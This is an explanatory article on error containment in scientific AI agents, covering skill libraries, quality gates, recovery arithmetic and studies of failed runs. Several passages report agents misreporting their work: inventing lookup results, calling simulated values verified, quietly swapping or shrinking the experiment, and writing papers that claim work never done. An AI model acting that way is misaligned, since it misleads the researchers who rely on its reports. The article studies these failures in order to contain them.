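# Containing and recovering from errors in scientific AI agents with layered skill libraries

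## Why long scientific runs fail, and what the layers are meant to do

A scientific AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out research computations by operating other software. Since 2025, researchers have built such agents for drug discovery, genetics, microscopy and other fields in which one answer depends on dozens of computing steps. Each step uses the output of earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil every later step. Many developers try to contain such mistakes with libraries of stored procedures, arranged in layers from single tools up to general rules of method.

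### Agents, tools and skills

An *agent* here is a language model that works in a loop. Given a task and a list of tools, the model writes a request to use one of them. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another request, and so on until it gives a final answer or the run hits a limit on time or money. The software around the model is called the *harness*. It builds the model's context (the text the model reads at each turn), runs the tool calls and controls the order of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts the harness as part of the agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, treats the two as separate because the same model often completes longer tasks in a better harness. Layered libraries are an attempt to improve the harness without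 changing the model.

Many tools now reach the model through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in late 2024. A tool's provider runs a small server that lists the tool's name, a description and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The harness shows this list to the model and passes the model's requests to the server in a standard format. The provider therefore writes the connection once, and it works with every harness that supports the protocol. The standard covers finding and calling a tool. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not cover the step from a scientist's question to the right inputs. For example, a schema that requires a population code cannot ensure that the code stands for the population the scientist meant.

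That kind of knowledge goes into a *skill*, a stored, reusable procedure that an agent loads when a task calls for it. In practice a skill is often a folder with a page of written instructions and some scripts. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) traces the idea from 2023, when systems such as Voyager kept a library of code for later use, to the instruction packages of 2026, which go by the file name SKILL.md. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, offer a formal definition. A skill is a tuple

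S = (C, π, T, R)

where C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the procedure itself (instructions, code or both), T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface: the skill's name, its inputs and what it returns. The definition separates skills from their neighbours. A tool performs a single operation and makes no decisions, and a plan serves one task and then disappears. Jiang and colleagues expect skills to be more reliable than plans for the reason that a tested library function is more reliable than code written on the spot. The comparison holds only if somebody has in fact tested the skill.

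### Three layers in a docking run

In a short drug-discovery pipeline, an agent might search a few thousand small molecules for the ones most likely to bind to a certain protein. The agent first prepares the protein by fetching its three-dimensional structure, removing water, adding the hydrogen atoms that most experimental structures lack, and marking out a box around the pocket where a drug would sit. A docking program then tries each molecule in many positions inside the box and scores the best position. The score estimates binding energy, so lower numbers mean tighter binding. Finally, the agent ranks the molecules and reports the top of the list.

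The bottom layer of the library consists of *tool wrappers*, each a fixed interface that sets one tool's inputs, outputs and basic checks. A wrapper for the docking program would reject a call that lacks the box coordinates, and would confirm afterwards that the output holds one score per molecule. The middle layer consists of *workflow templates*, written procedures that run several tools in order, with checks and fallbacks. For example, if experimenters have already measured the protein's structure with a known compound in the pocket, a docking template might have the agent dock that compound before the main run and compare the predicted position with the measured one. A gap of more than about two ångströms (0.2 nanometres) suggests that the box or the preparation is wrong.

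The top layer holds *governing principles*, which are general rules on planning, evidence or reporting that apply to every workflow. One might forbid the agent from reporting a score it cannot trace to an output file. The drug discovery agent described in *MolClaw* (2026) has all three layers, including 26 governing principles.

Checks are spread across the layers mostly because each layer has different information. A wrapper has only the inputs and outputs of a single call, so it can detect a missing score but not a box placed on the wrong side of the protein. The template can expose that mistake by providing a second result for comparison. Principles also apply to improvised work that has no template, but they are the weakest layer in one respect, because a principle is usually just text in the model's context and the model may not follow it.

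### Silent errors

Some failures, such as a missing file or a crash in the docking program, produce an error message that the harness can act on. A *silent error* is a wrong result that triggers no error or warning, so the next step uses it as if it were right. For example, the agent might sort docking scores from highest to lowest when lower scores are better. Nothing crashes and the table has the right columns, but the worst molecules in the collection are at the top of the list.

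Silent errors are a bigger problem in science than in most other work, because researchers usually run a computation when they don't know the answer, so they have no expected value to check the result against. Scientific programs also return a number for almost any well-formed input, even a meaningless one. Balis and colleagues give the example of a confused population code, where the genetic analysis runs properly but on the wrong people, and the error spreads into the results. Later experiments sometimes expose such errors, but in the docking case a chemist may first spend weeks on molecules that were never going to work. Wrongly ranking a good molecule at the bottom of the list is worse, because nobody will test it and discover the error.

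One error can also cause errors in later steps, which is called a *cascading failure*. The longer a run continues after the first mistake, the more of its output is suspect. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the first fault typically came about a fifth of the way in.

Software for managing long pipelines is older than language models. Workflow engines such as Snakemake, Nextflow, Pegasus and Galaxy take a description of the steps and the files each one needs. They work out the order, distribute the jobs across the available computers and retry those that fail. They also keep *provenance*, the record of which file, tool and step a reported value came from. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) lists provenance and the ability to rerun an analysis among the original purposes of such systems. *AgentR* (Samanta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares the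 engines with newer agent software and reports that Snakemake recovers fully after an interruption and Galaxy recovers partially.

These engines deal well with loud failures, but by default they count a step as successful if the program ends without an error code and the expected files exist, so the upside-down ranking passes. The engines also don't choose the steps. A scientist has to turn the question into a workflow, and language models were at first poor substitutes: in a trial by Alam and Roy that Balis and colleagues cite, GPT-4o produced Galaxy workflows with 93% structural accuracy, but none ran without manual correction. Agents take over the choice of steps, which adds a new difficulty because a model may respond to the same request differently each time. Samanta and colleagues add retries, saved state and format checks to a literature-review system and report that 99.2% of its language-model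 jobs completed. That figure reflects only loud failures, since a job that misjudges a paper in the correct format also counts as completed.

### Gates and recovery

A *quality gate* is a check that an output must pass before the next step may use it. The simplest gates test form, such as whether there is one score per molecule. Others test whether a value is physically possible, or compare it with a known case, as the trial docking does. A gate can also be a second language model that judges the output. This is flexible, but the second model can make the same kinds of errors as any language model. A gate's position matters as much as what it tests, because a check at the end of a run may reveal an error only after every later step has used the bad value. *Error isolation* means keeping an error within the step where it arose, which requires checking each output before the next step uses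 it.

*Recovery* is the response to a failed check. The simplest response is a retry, which suits temporary problems such as an overloaded server. If the input caused the failure, the same call will fail again, so the agent has to repair the input or the code. A fallback switches to another tool. If the problem began several steps earlier, the run can resume from a *checkpoint*, a saved state. The last resort is to call a human, which adds to that person's work. In An's pilot study, where one researcher directed several models to produce exam questions, recovering from tool failures and checking the origin of data became a main part of the researcher's work.

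All of these methods come from ordinary computing, and Wang and colleagues explain why they work less well with agents. When a request fails, a conventional program repeats it exactly, but an agent's model writes it again, and the new version may differ. A checkpoint can also be intact and still contain a wrong assumption, which returns when the checkpoint is restored. Restoring an earlier state also does not undo effects outside the system. For example, it does not cancel an order the agent has already placed with a chemical supplier.

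### How errors compound

The case for gates is partly arithmetic. Let p be the probability that one step gives a right result, let n be the number of steps, and suppose that errors strike independently and that any single error spoils the final answer. The whole run is then right with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95 and n = 50,

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

so a run whose every step is 95% reliable succeeds 7.7% of the time. Better steps help but do not remove the problem. Even at 99% per step the chance drops below one half at 69 steps.

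Now put a gate after every step. It catches a share c of errors, and a retry repairs a share r of those it catches. If the repair fails, the run stops. Each step then has three possible outcomes:

- right, at once or after repair: a = p + (1 − p)·c·r
- stopped: s = (1 − p)·c·(1 − r)
- silently wrong: u = (1 − p)·(1 − c)

With c = 0.9 and r = 0.8 these come to 0.986, 0.009 and 0.005. Over the whole run,

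- P(ends right) = aⁿ = 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.49
- P(stops) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ = 1 − 0.991⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36
- P(ends silently wrong) = (1 − s)ⁿ − aⁿ ≈ 0.14

The calculation assumes that later gates never catch earlier errors, which is a little pessimistic. It also assumes that gates work as well on spoiled data as on good data, which is optimistic. Changing one number at a time shows what each part contributes.

| Fifty steps, 95% reliable each | Ends right | Stops | Ends silently wrong | Right, among finished runs |
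|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 7.7% | 0% | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| Gate catches 90%, no repair | 7.7% | 90.0% | 2.3% | 76.9% |
| Gate catches 90%, repair works 80% of the time | 49.4% | 36.4% | 14.2% | 77.7% |
| Same, with 5% false alarms | 30.5% | 60.7% | 8.9% | 77.5% |
| Gate catches 90%, repair always works | 77.8% | 0% | 22.2% | 77.8% |
| Gate catches 99%, repair works 80% of the time | 59.3% | 39.2% | 1.5% | 97.5% |

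The last column is what matters to someone holding a finished result, and it hardly changes unless the gate improves. Repair determines how many runs finish, but it does very little to make a finished run more trustworthy. Perfect repair even increases the number of silently wrong endings, because runs that would have stopped now continue to the end. A higher completion rate after adding recovery is therefore weak evidence that a system's answers are more often right.

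False alarms, where a gate rejects a correct output, can keep good runs from finishing. The fourth row shows what happens if a gate rejects 5% of correct outputs and the repair step then saves four in five of them, as it does with real errors. Finished runs are about as trustworthy as before, but fewer than four in ten runs finish. That alone can make a strict gate on every step a bad choice.

Independence is the shakier assumption. Chen and colleagues treat independent compounding as a null model, and the measurements support that caution. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts that it would solve 0.758⁴, or 33%, of tasks about four times as long. It solved 22.2%. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors, because an agent that has made one wrong call tends to persist in it, but this explanation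 does not quite work. If one error is enough to spoil a run, nothing that happens afterwards can change the share of runs without any error. Success can then fall faster than the formula predicts only if *first* errors become more likely in longer tasks. The ten-model average, by contrast, was higher than the formula predicts. It fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, where the formula gives about a third.

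Dependence between errors can make the overall share of error-free runs look better. Suppose half of all runs involve easy proteins, with 99% reliability per step, and half involve hard ones, with 91%. Average reliability per step is still 95%, but about 31% of fifty-step runs are free of errors, almost all of them on easy proteins.

The serious harm from dependence is in recovery. If every retry has a fresh 80% chance of success, two retries repair 96% of the errors a gate catches. If four fifths of errors are fixed on the first retry and the rest never are, the second retry repairs nothing more. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning problems, describes the second situation, in which even a majority vote over many attempts does not help once a model is consistently wrong on a single step. Earlier mistakes in the model's context can also cause new ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*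 (2025) estimates from a manual review of failed runs that something like this occurred in 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark, though it notes that judging single steps in such tasks is subjective. A gate has the same weakness if it shares the agent's assumptions. A model that takes high docking scores for good ones will approve the upside-down ranking when it checks its own work, so c is close to zero for that error, whatever its average.

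### Improving models and the credit for a result

Raising p directly would make much of this machinery less necessary, and p is rising. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR (2026) estimated that the longest horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on tasks that have checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon at about a work week and adds that most of the human times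 behind the new figures are estimates.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Horizons may also be much shorter on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google, at 80% success, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long.

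Under the simple formula, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of run that a model can complete at a given reliability. A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase in a year. If scientific work followed the same trend, the error rate per step would fall from 5% to 0.5% in a year, and the success rate of the ungated fifty-step run would rise from 7.7% to 78%. But the horizon is measured at 50% success, which is a low standard for research. Under the same formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 23 minutes.

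This pace also makes it hard to tell what a library contributes. If a team adds a skill library and moves to a newer model in the same season, it cannot credit the gain to the library. An *ablation* addresses this by removing one part of a system and keeping the rest fixed, to measure what that part contributes. A second method, *fault injection*, measures c directly by introducing known faults and checking whether the system catches them.

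Balis and colleagues ran an ablation on the translation step that workflow engines leave to the scientist. They gave three models 150 requests for genetic analyses and counted how often each model extracted every parameter correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 44% of requests without skills and 83% with all five skills. Two skills that list population codes and gene coordinates were enough to bring it to 80%. The reference answers required exact coordinates, so much of the improvement came from looking up values. For the small model GPT-4.1-mini, those two skills raised accuracy from 27% to 71%, but loading the other three as well lowered it to 62%.

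## Where errors enter in failed agent runs

How many errors a gate can catch depends on which mistakes start failures and whether anything in the run could reveal them. In 2026, several groups investigated this by reading complete agent runs step by step. Most of these runs involved web research, programming or computer administration, and a small share involved science.

### Early faults and unused evidence

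Wang and colleagues, at Villanova University, studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at questions that call for web searches and some calculation. For each run, they filled in an *episode record* that traces one error from where it entered to the final failure. The record notes which later steps reused the bad information, what evidence contradicted it, how the system responded, and which controls could have detected the fault and reached it.

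Anthropic's Claude, a language model, filled in all the records. Wang and colleagues have no figures for how well it agrees with human annotators on the same task, but people had already marked a decisive mistake in each Who&When run. Claude placed the origin within one step of that mistake in 59% of runs, and in 45% of the longer runs, where a chance match is less likely. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because the wrong belief that led to a decisive mistake may have arisen earlier in the run.

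The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. In 42% of runs the fault was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In another 26% an agent invented something, such as the result of a lookup it had never performed. The fault originated in the connection to a tool in only seven runs.

In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input but did not act on it. Usually the agent never mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the problem and continued anyway. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were simulated but still reported the affected gyms as verified.

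Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, mostly by retrying or replanning, but no response removed the bad information. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. This is partly because each episode record follows the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure, which excludes any fault the agents fully repaired in time. In most of the 11 runs where Claude placed the origin later than the human label did, the agents had made the labelled mistake and then fixed it. Failed runs alone therefore cannot show how often recovery works.

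Claude judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Restoring a checkpoint also requires something else to detect the error first. An independent judge that reads the unused evidence would have addressed 74% of the faults, and a fixed statement of the task, agreed before work began, would have addressed 67%. These figures are opinions about finished runs, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The 74% figure also adds little to the finding that 72% of runs contained contrary evidence.

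One result does not depend on Claude. A text search of the whole Who&When collection showed that a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the lead agent in 26 of the 58 hand-built runs. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In a scientific pipeline, a harness meant to contain errors would then be introducing one silently.

### What happens after the first mistake

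Measuring recovery requires successful runs as well as failed ones. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs of both kinds. Of these, 1,851 came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 565 from SWE-bench, in which agents fix real software, and 102 from BixBench, a set of bioinformatics analyses. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if the agent committed to something that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that led away from a solution.

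After a first mistake, 69.5% of runs never solved the task, but software agents still solved it 72% of the time, compared with only 19% for command-line agents. The software agents were worse at noticing their mistakes and did not mention 76% of them in their reasoning. Rahman and colleagues attribute the software agents' better recovery to their environment, where a failing test exposes a bad fix whether or not the agent suspects one. The two benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback. In both domains, however, agents that noticed a mistake recovered at a rate within two percentage points of those that did not, so noticing a mistake seems to help little on its own.

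The BixBench agents were bad at both noticing errors and recovering from them, though the sample is small. Bioinformatics analyses rarely come with a test that fails when the answer is wrong. Docking a known compound before the main run, as in the earlier example, is one way to build such a test.

The mistakes that start failures also differ from those that are easiest to see. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and wrong parameters, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. A developer who counts error messages would therefore spend too much effort on tool calls, many of which fail because of an earlier bad decision. Language models classified the mistakes, and two of them agreed only moderately well on the broad categories.

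Mistakes also come in clusters. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. On the command line, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering may occur because some tasks are hard throughout, not because one error causes the next. At these rates, a streak of wrong steps lasts only about 1.7 steps on average in software engineering and 2.4 on the command line. The agent then takes steps that are reasonable in themselves but depend on earlier mistakes. About 84% of failed runs in these two domains ended on a step annotators had marked correct, so a gate that checks only the latest step would often detect no error.

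Two further results limit what early checks can do. In 43% of failed runs, the annotators found no single first mistake, and the failure built up gradually. First mistakes were also not always early. In failed command-line runs, the median first mistake was at step 7 and the median length was 24 steps, but in failed software runs the median first mistake was at step 14 and the median length was 23 steps. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), based on manual annotations of 1,794 coding runs, reports instead that failures typically began within the first few steps. The difference may come from definitions, since Rahman and colleagues do not count passive reading as a mistake and software agents often start by reading code.

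### Locating the mistake automatically

People cannot read every run, so Rahman and colleagues tested whether six large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could find the first mistake. Their benchmark, TRAVERSE, contains 1,423 of the runs. The best model identified the exact step of the first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed command-line runs. The best score on BixBench was 63.2%, but half of its failed runs had fewer than ten steps, which makes guessing easier.

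They then trained a much smaller model, Scout, with 4 billion parameters. A larger model received the correct label for every step and wrote out reasons for it. Scout first learned to imitate these explanations. In a second stage it wrote its own analyses and received a reward for matching the labels. For a failed run the reward was

r = 0.7 · (R_c · R_i) + 0.3 · V

where R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout marked correct, R_i is the share of wrong steps that it marked wrong, and V is 1 if it correctly judged that the run contained a mistake and 0 otherwise. The multiplication matters because most steps are correct. If the reward used the average of the two shares, a model that approved every step would score 0.5 on that part without finding a single mistake. With the product it scores zero.

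To measure the gain in reliability, Rahman and colleagues let agents attempt each task several times and had Scout pick one attempt. On Terminal-Bench, single attempts succeeded 81.8% of the time and Scout's picks 90.2%. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench (75.6% to 78.0%) and BixBench (50.1% to 53.2%). Scout was not trained on any BixBench runs, so some of its skill carried over to science, but that gain of about three percentage points required sixteen attempts per task. Scout also chose only among finished runs, so it discarded bad runs without containing the errors inside them. Rahman and colleagues suggest using such a verifier to interrupt a run at the first mistake, but they have not yet tried this.

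### Longer tasks

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how task length affects success. Its benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens short tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. The study covers 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. In every setting, success dropped sharply beyond some length, and that length varied widely. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini succeeded on 92.6% of the shortest tasks, then 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks grew longer. If errors were independent, it would still complete ten of the shortest tasks in a row 46% of the time.

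The design of the experiment explains some of that collapse. The robot agent wrote its whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so it could not correct mistakes such as reaching for a second cube while still holding the first. Planning errors accounted for 94.9% of failures in that setting, which is hardly surprising. For the web and operating-system tasks, the researchers started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the scores would have fallen somewhat on a second attempt even if the tasks had stayed the same length.

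Wang, Bai and colleagues found that the causes of failure differed between models. Memory limits accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but 2.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's, which more often involved a misread environment or instruction. A library built around one model's weaknesses may therefore work poorly with that model's successor. They also conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but their figures do not establish this because they break down failures by setting and model, not by task length.

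HORIZON also has a category for accumulated errors, but it accounts for only 0.1% of failures and appears only in the operating-system tasks. This seems to contradict the clusters that Rahman and colleagues found. Labelling probably explains the difference, because a run that fails through a bad plan and its consequences can count only as a planning error.

### Failures in actual research

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper with little human help. Six agents, mostly running Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled planning and evaluation, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted.

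One failed project shows how an error can cause others. The project needed a working copy of Dreamer, an established system that learns to act by predicting its environment. Claude Code rewrote Dreamer in a different programming framework and accidentally gave it dummy rewards of zero instead of the real ones. The part of the system that estimates future reward had nothing to learn from. Training became unstable, the plots showed zeros and the evaluation scores became meaningless. The copy performed 95% below published results, but the agents still compared the new method with it. An evaluation agent rejected the experiment only at the end. A gate that checked the copy against the published results would have stopped the project before the agents tested the new method against it.

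In another attempt, Claude Code introduced the error while trying to recover from slow training. The project was meant to test a new way of searching through possible plans, but training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour. Claude Code treated the delay as a bug and replaced the search with a standard method. The new program ran, but it no longer tested the original idea. The evaluation agent noticed the change in this case, but a gate that checked only whether training had finished would have counted the repair as a success.

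Trehan and Chopra also gave the coding agent a file of general instructions, much like the governing principles at the top of a layered library. The agent still kept returning to outdated commands and software. The evaluation agents tended to report success because they read the coding agent's summaries rather than the raw logs.

They report that splitting the coding work into modular tasks prevented errors from cascading. For example, they separated writing code from running it, which allowed a check in between. This is an observation from practice, not a measured effect, since they ran no ablations and changed several parts of the system between projects. They also chose the successful project partly because it was easier to carry out.

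### Newer models and scientific work

Most of the models in these studies are now old, but stronger ones still have similar problems. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 unsolved research problems from scientists, most of whom had ties to US national laboratories. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the scientists' conditions. An integrity check rejected 114, most often because a paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's logs. One failed item was enough for rejection. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of 15 problems and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while six of the nine agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead should be treated with some caution. Lee and colleagues also found that agents checked their own work leniently, rarely went back on earlier choices and sometimes quietly reduced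 the scope of the task.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents could not backtrack from failing approaches, even with almost unlimited computing power for the model. *SciWorkBench* (2026) reports that agents working on scientific tasks often check that the code runs and the files exist, but not whether the result is plausible.

The failures also tend to be silent. In the astronomy tasks of *Plausible but Wrong* (2026), the small model GPT-4o-mini failed mainly by writing valid code that gave believable but wrong answers. Supplying full domain information raised its score from 0.15 to 0.85, which suggests a library can prevent some errors that would be hard to detect at a later gate. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes how a small flaw can grow when a scientific tool returns only part of the available data and the agent treats it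 as complete.

A transcript may not be enough to find such errors. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, collected 800 research runs in seven sciences and compared two automatic judges with human experts on 50 of them. A model that read only the transcript found 63.5% of the failure patterns the experts had marked, while an agent that could also open the data and run the code found 80.7%. The agent also had a more detailed procedure, so file access may not explain the whole difference.

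The studies differ a good deal in how directly they bear on science and in how far they rely on models for their labels.

| Study | Material | Kind of work | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 95 failed runs | Mostly web questions | Claude |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,794 runs | Command-line coding | People |
| Rahman and colleagues | 2,518 runs | Command line and software, 4% bioinformatics | People for first mistakes, models for types |
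| HORIZON | 3,132 runs | Web, operating systems, databases, robot arms | A model, compared with people on 40 runs |
| Fei and colleagues | 800 runs | Computational research in seven sciences | A model, compared with people on 50 runs |
| Trehan and Chopra | 4 projects | Machine-learning research | The researchers' own observations |

Unused evidence and weak recovery appear under several methods and probably carry over to science. The exact percentages probably do not.

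### Requirements for containment

Tool wrappers alone would miss most of the faults that start failures. Faulty actions made up only 24% of first mistakes in the larger study, and tool connections caused only 7 of the 95 failures at Villanova. A containment design therefore also has to check the plan, which the workflow template should handle. The template can set the question, the data and the conditions for success before the agent begins, so that gates can check the work against them. Because many first mistakes come late or have no single location, the template also needs gates later in the run, especially after results that many subsequent steps will use.

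A gate should use information that the agent has not already interpreted, such as raw logs, output files or a case with a known answer. A wrapper can also report whether a tool returned all of its data. A gate that reads only the agent's summary is likely to repeat the agent's mistake.

After a failed check, the system has to withdraw the wrong belief and everything that depends on it. Provenance makes this possible by showing which results used the bad value. Returning to an earlier state helps only if the plan or the information also changes. The template should also list acceptable fallbacks in advance, because an agent free to improvise may replace the experiment with an easier one. When no acceptable fallback remains, the harness should report that there is no result.

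*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found process errors in 36.9% of successful runs. Gaps in the evidence were the most common type, but they were less closely linked to failure than rarer errors such as missed checks. A gate that halts the run at every gap would stop many runs that would otherwise succeed, so the strictest gates belong where an error would change the scientific conclusion.

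## Tool wrappers in visualization, microscopy and spatial analysis

Only about a quarter of the failures that Rahman and colleagues studied began with invalid commands or wrong parameters, but software can exclude these errors more reliably than any others. A tool wrapper excludes them with a *typed interface*, which lists the operations an agent may request and specifies the type, units and allowed range of each input. Software can then reject a bad request before anything runs. Systems in visualization, microscopy and spatial analysis show which errors a wrapper can exclude and which still get past it.

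### Fixed tools instead of generated code

*Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis* (Lee, Jourdain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for ParaView, a program for analysing and displaying simulation results. The team works at Kitware, which leads ParaView's development. A user asks a question in plain language, such as whether the air flow separates from the upper surface of a wing. A language model picks tools from a fixed list (38 in one configuration) and sets their inputs, but never writes ParaView code. Ordinary software runs the tools and returns numbers, which the model then explains.

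It also has a small file of expert knowledge, which the team calls an *ontology*. The entry for flow separation lists the quantities that reveal it, the tools that extract those quantities and the checks to run afterwards.

Fixed tools remove two of the four classes of error that Zhao, Wang and colleagues found in generated visualization scripts: calls to functions that ParaView does not have, and mistakes in the processing modules. The model chooses from a list of functions that exist, and each tool assembles its own modules.

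The tools handle missing parameters by supplying defaults and looking up names. The flow solver FUN3D stores skin friction under the name Cf, while OpenFOAM stores wall shear stress under wallShearStress, so a script written for one solver can run on the other's data and return nothing useful. The Kitware tools accept the phrase "skin friction" and find the right array. This default can also cause errors, because Cf is wall shear stress divided by a reference pressure. The two arrays change sign at the same place, so either can locate separation, but comparing their values across solvers would give a wrong answer without any warning.

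An agent can still choose the wrong analysis. In one demonstration, Lee, Jourdain and colleagues looked for the main features of the pressure field over a wing. A direct search for peaks, troughs and saddle points returned 342 points, many produced by noise in the simulation mesh. Smoothing out the weakest features before searching reduced the count to 213. An agent that skipped the smoothing would make a valid tool call and get a misleading list.

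The fixed list of tools stops the model from inventing functions but not from inventing inputs. In another demonstration, the model requested a field named "Pressure" when the field was actually named "p", and the tool returned nothing. A change in ParaView's programming interface also broke a tool call, and the developers had to update the wrapper. That update fixes the problem for every later run, whereas an agent that writes scripts may repeat the mistake.

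A tool can also return a precise number that the data cannot support. The boundary-layer tool reported a shape factor of about 2 for the air next to the wing. The shape factor describes how speed changes with distance from the surface, and is about 1.4 for turbulent flow and 2.6 for smooth flow. The team checked another field and concluded that the flow was turbulent but the mesh was too coarse, with only three or four cells across the layer. A wrapper could count those cells and attach a warning to the result.

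Lee, Jourdain and colleagues support the design mainly with argument and demonstrations. They did not benchmark it against generated scripts, and the numbers in several of their fluid-dynamics examples are illustrative. They ran a small ablation of the ontology with GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model. On 34 questions about what results mean, the model scored 41% without the ontology, 91% with the relevant entry in its context, and only 56% with the whole ontology, so a library needs to supply the relevant entry as well as contain it.

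The ontology had no measurable effect on which tools the model chose. This weakens the argument for the design, because the ontology is meant to reduce the one class of error that fixed tools do not prevent. It may still help the model use tools in the right order, which the usual measures of tool selection do not capture.

### A microscopy skill from start to finish

Unlike a bad chart, which an analyst can redo, a bad command to a microscope can damage the instrument or the specimen. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) presents NUANCE-MCP, which gives agents 30 typed tools and six skills for electron microscopy. Its schemas limit stage tilt to ±80°, for example, and exposure to 0.001–60 seconds.

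In one test, the researchers told the agent to tilt the stage to 95°. The agent made the call, but the server rejected it before it reached the simulated microscope and returned an error naming the input and its limit. The agent then proposed an angle within range. In the first version of the software, each tool had its own checks, and out-of-range values often produced obscure errors from the manufacturer's software.

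One of the skills, eels_survey, covers electron energy-loss spectroscopy, which identifies elements from the energy that electrons lose as they pass through a specimen. The skill has five steps:

1. The agent asks which functions the connected instrument supports. This skill needs spectroscopy and control of the optics.
2. The agent reads the microscope's current state.
3. The agent records a reference spectrum of the electrons that lost no energy, which marks zero on the energy scale.
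4. The agent records the higher-loss part of the spectrum, where each element produces jumps, or *edges*, at characteristic energies. The acquisition tool takes typed inputs for the energy offset, the slit and the dispersion (how widely the energies spread across the detector).
5. The agent identifies the edges and reports them with the provenance of the measurement.

The first step handles instruments that lack a function. Each instrument's *adapter*, the code that connects it, declares which of 24 families of functions the instrument supports. If spectroscopy is missing, the skill stops before it measures anything. If the agent calls the tool anyway, the server returns the status "UNSUPPORTED" with a reason. Dos Reis and Dravid describe no automatic switch to another method, so someone still has to decide what to do next.

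The software enforces the limits on each call but not the order of the steps, which the model takes from the skill's written instructions. A small local model passed between 12 and 15 of 15 tests, depending on the run, and the failures came from calls made in the wrong order. An agent that skipped the reference spectrum could misread the energy scale even if every call it made was valid.

A value within the allowed range can also be wrong for the experiment. Iron has an edge near 708 electronvolts, and oxygen has one near 532. If the agent is looking for iron but records a narrow window around the oxygen edge, every input still passes the range checks. The last step, which produces the scientific answer, has the least protection. None of the 30 tools is specifically for identifying edges, and the developers leave quantitative analysis of spectra to a separate package, HyperSpy.

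All the evidence comes from a simulator. All 120 tests that do not involve a language model passed, which shows that the software applies its rules but not how many harmful commands those rules would stop on a real microscope. Dos Reis and Dravid avoid calling the limits a safety system because a permitted exposure can still ruin a delicate specimen. They expect laboratories to keep hardware interlocks and human approval for risky operations.

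### Error classes and fallback labels in NORA
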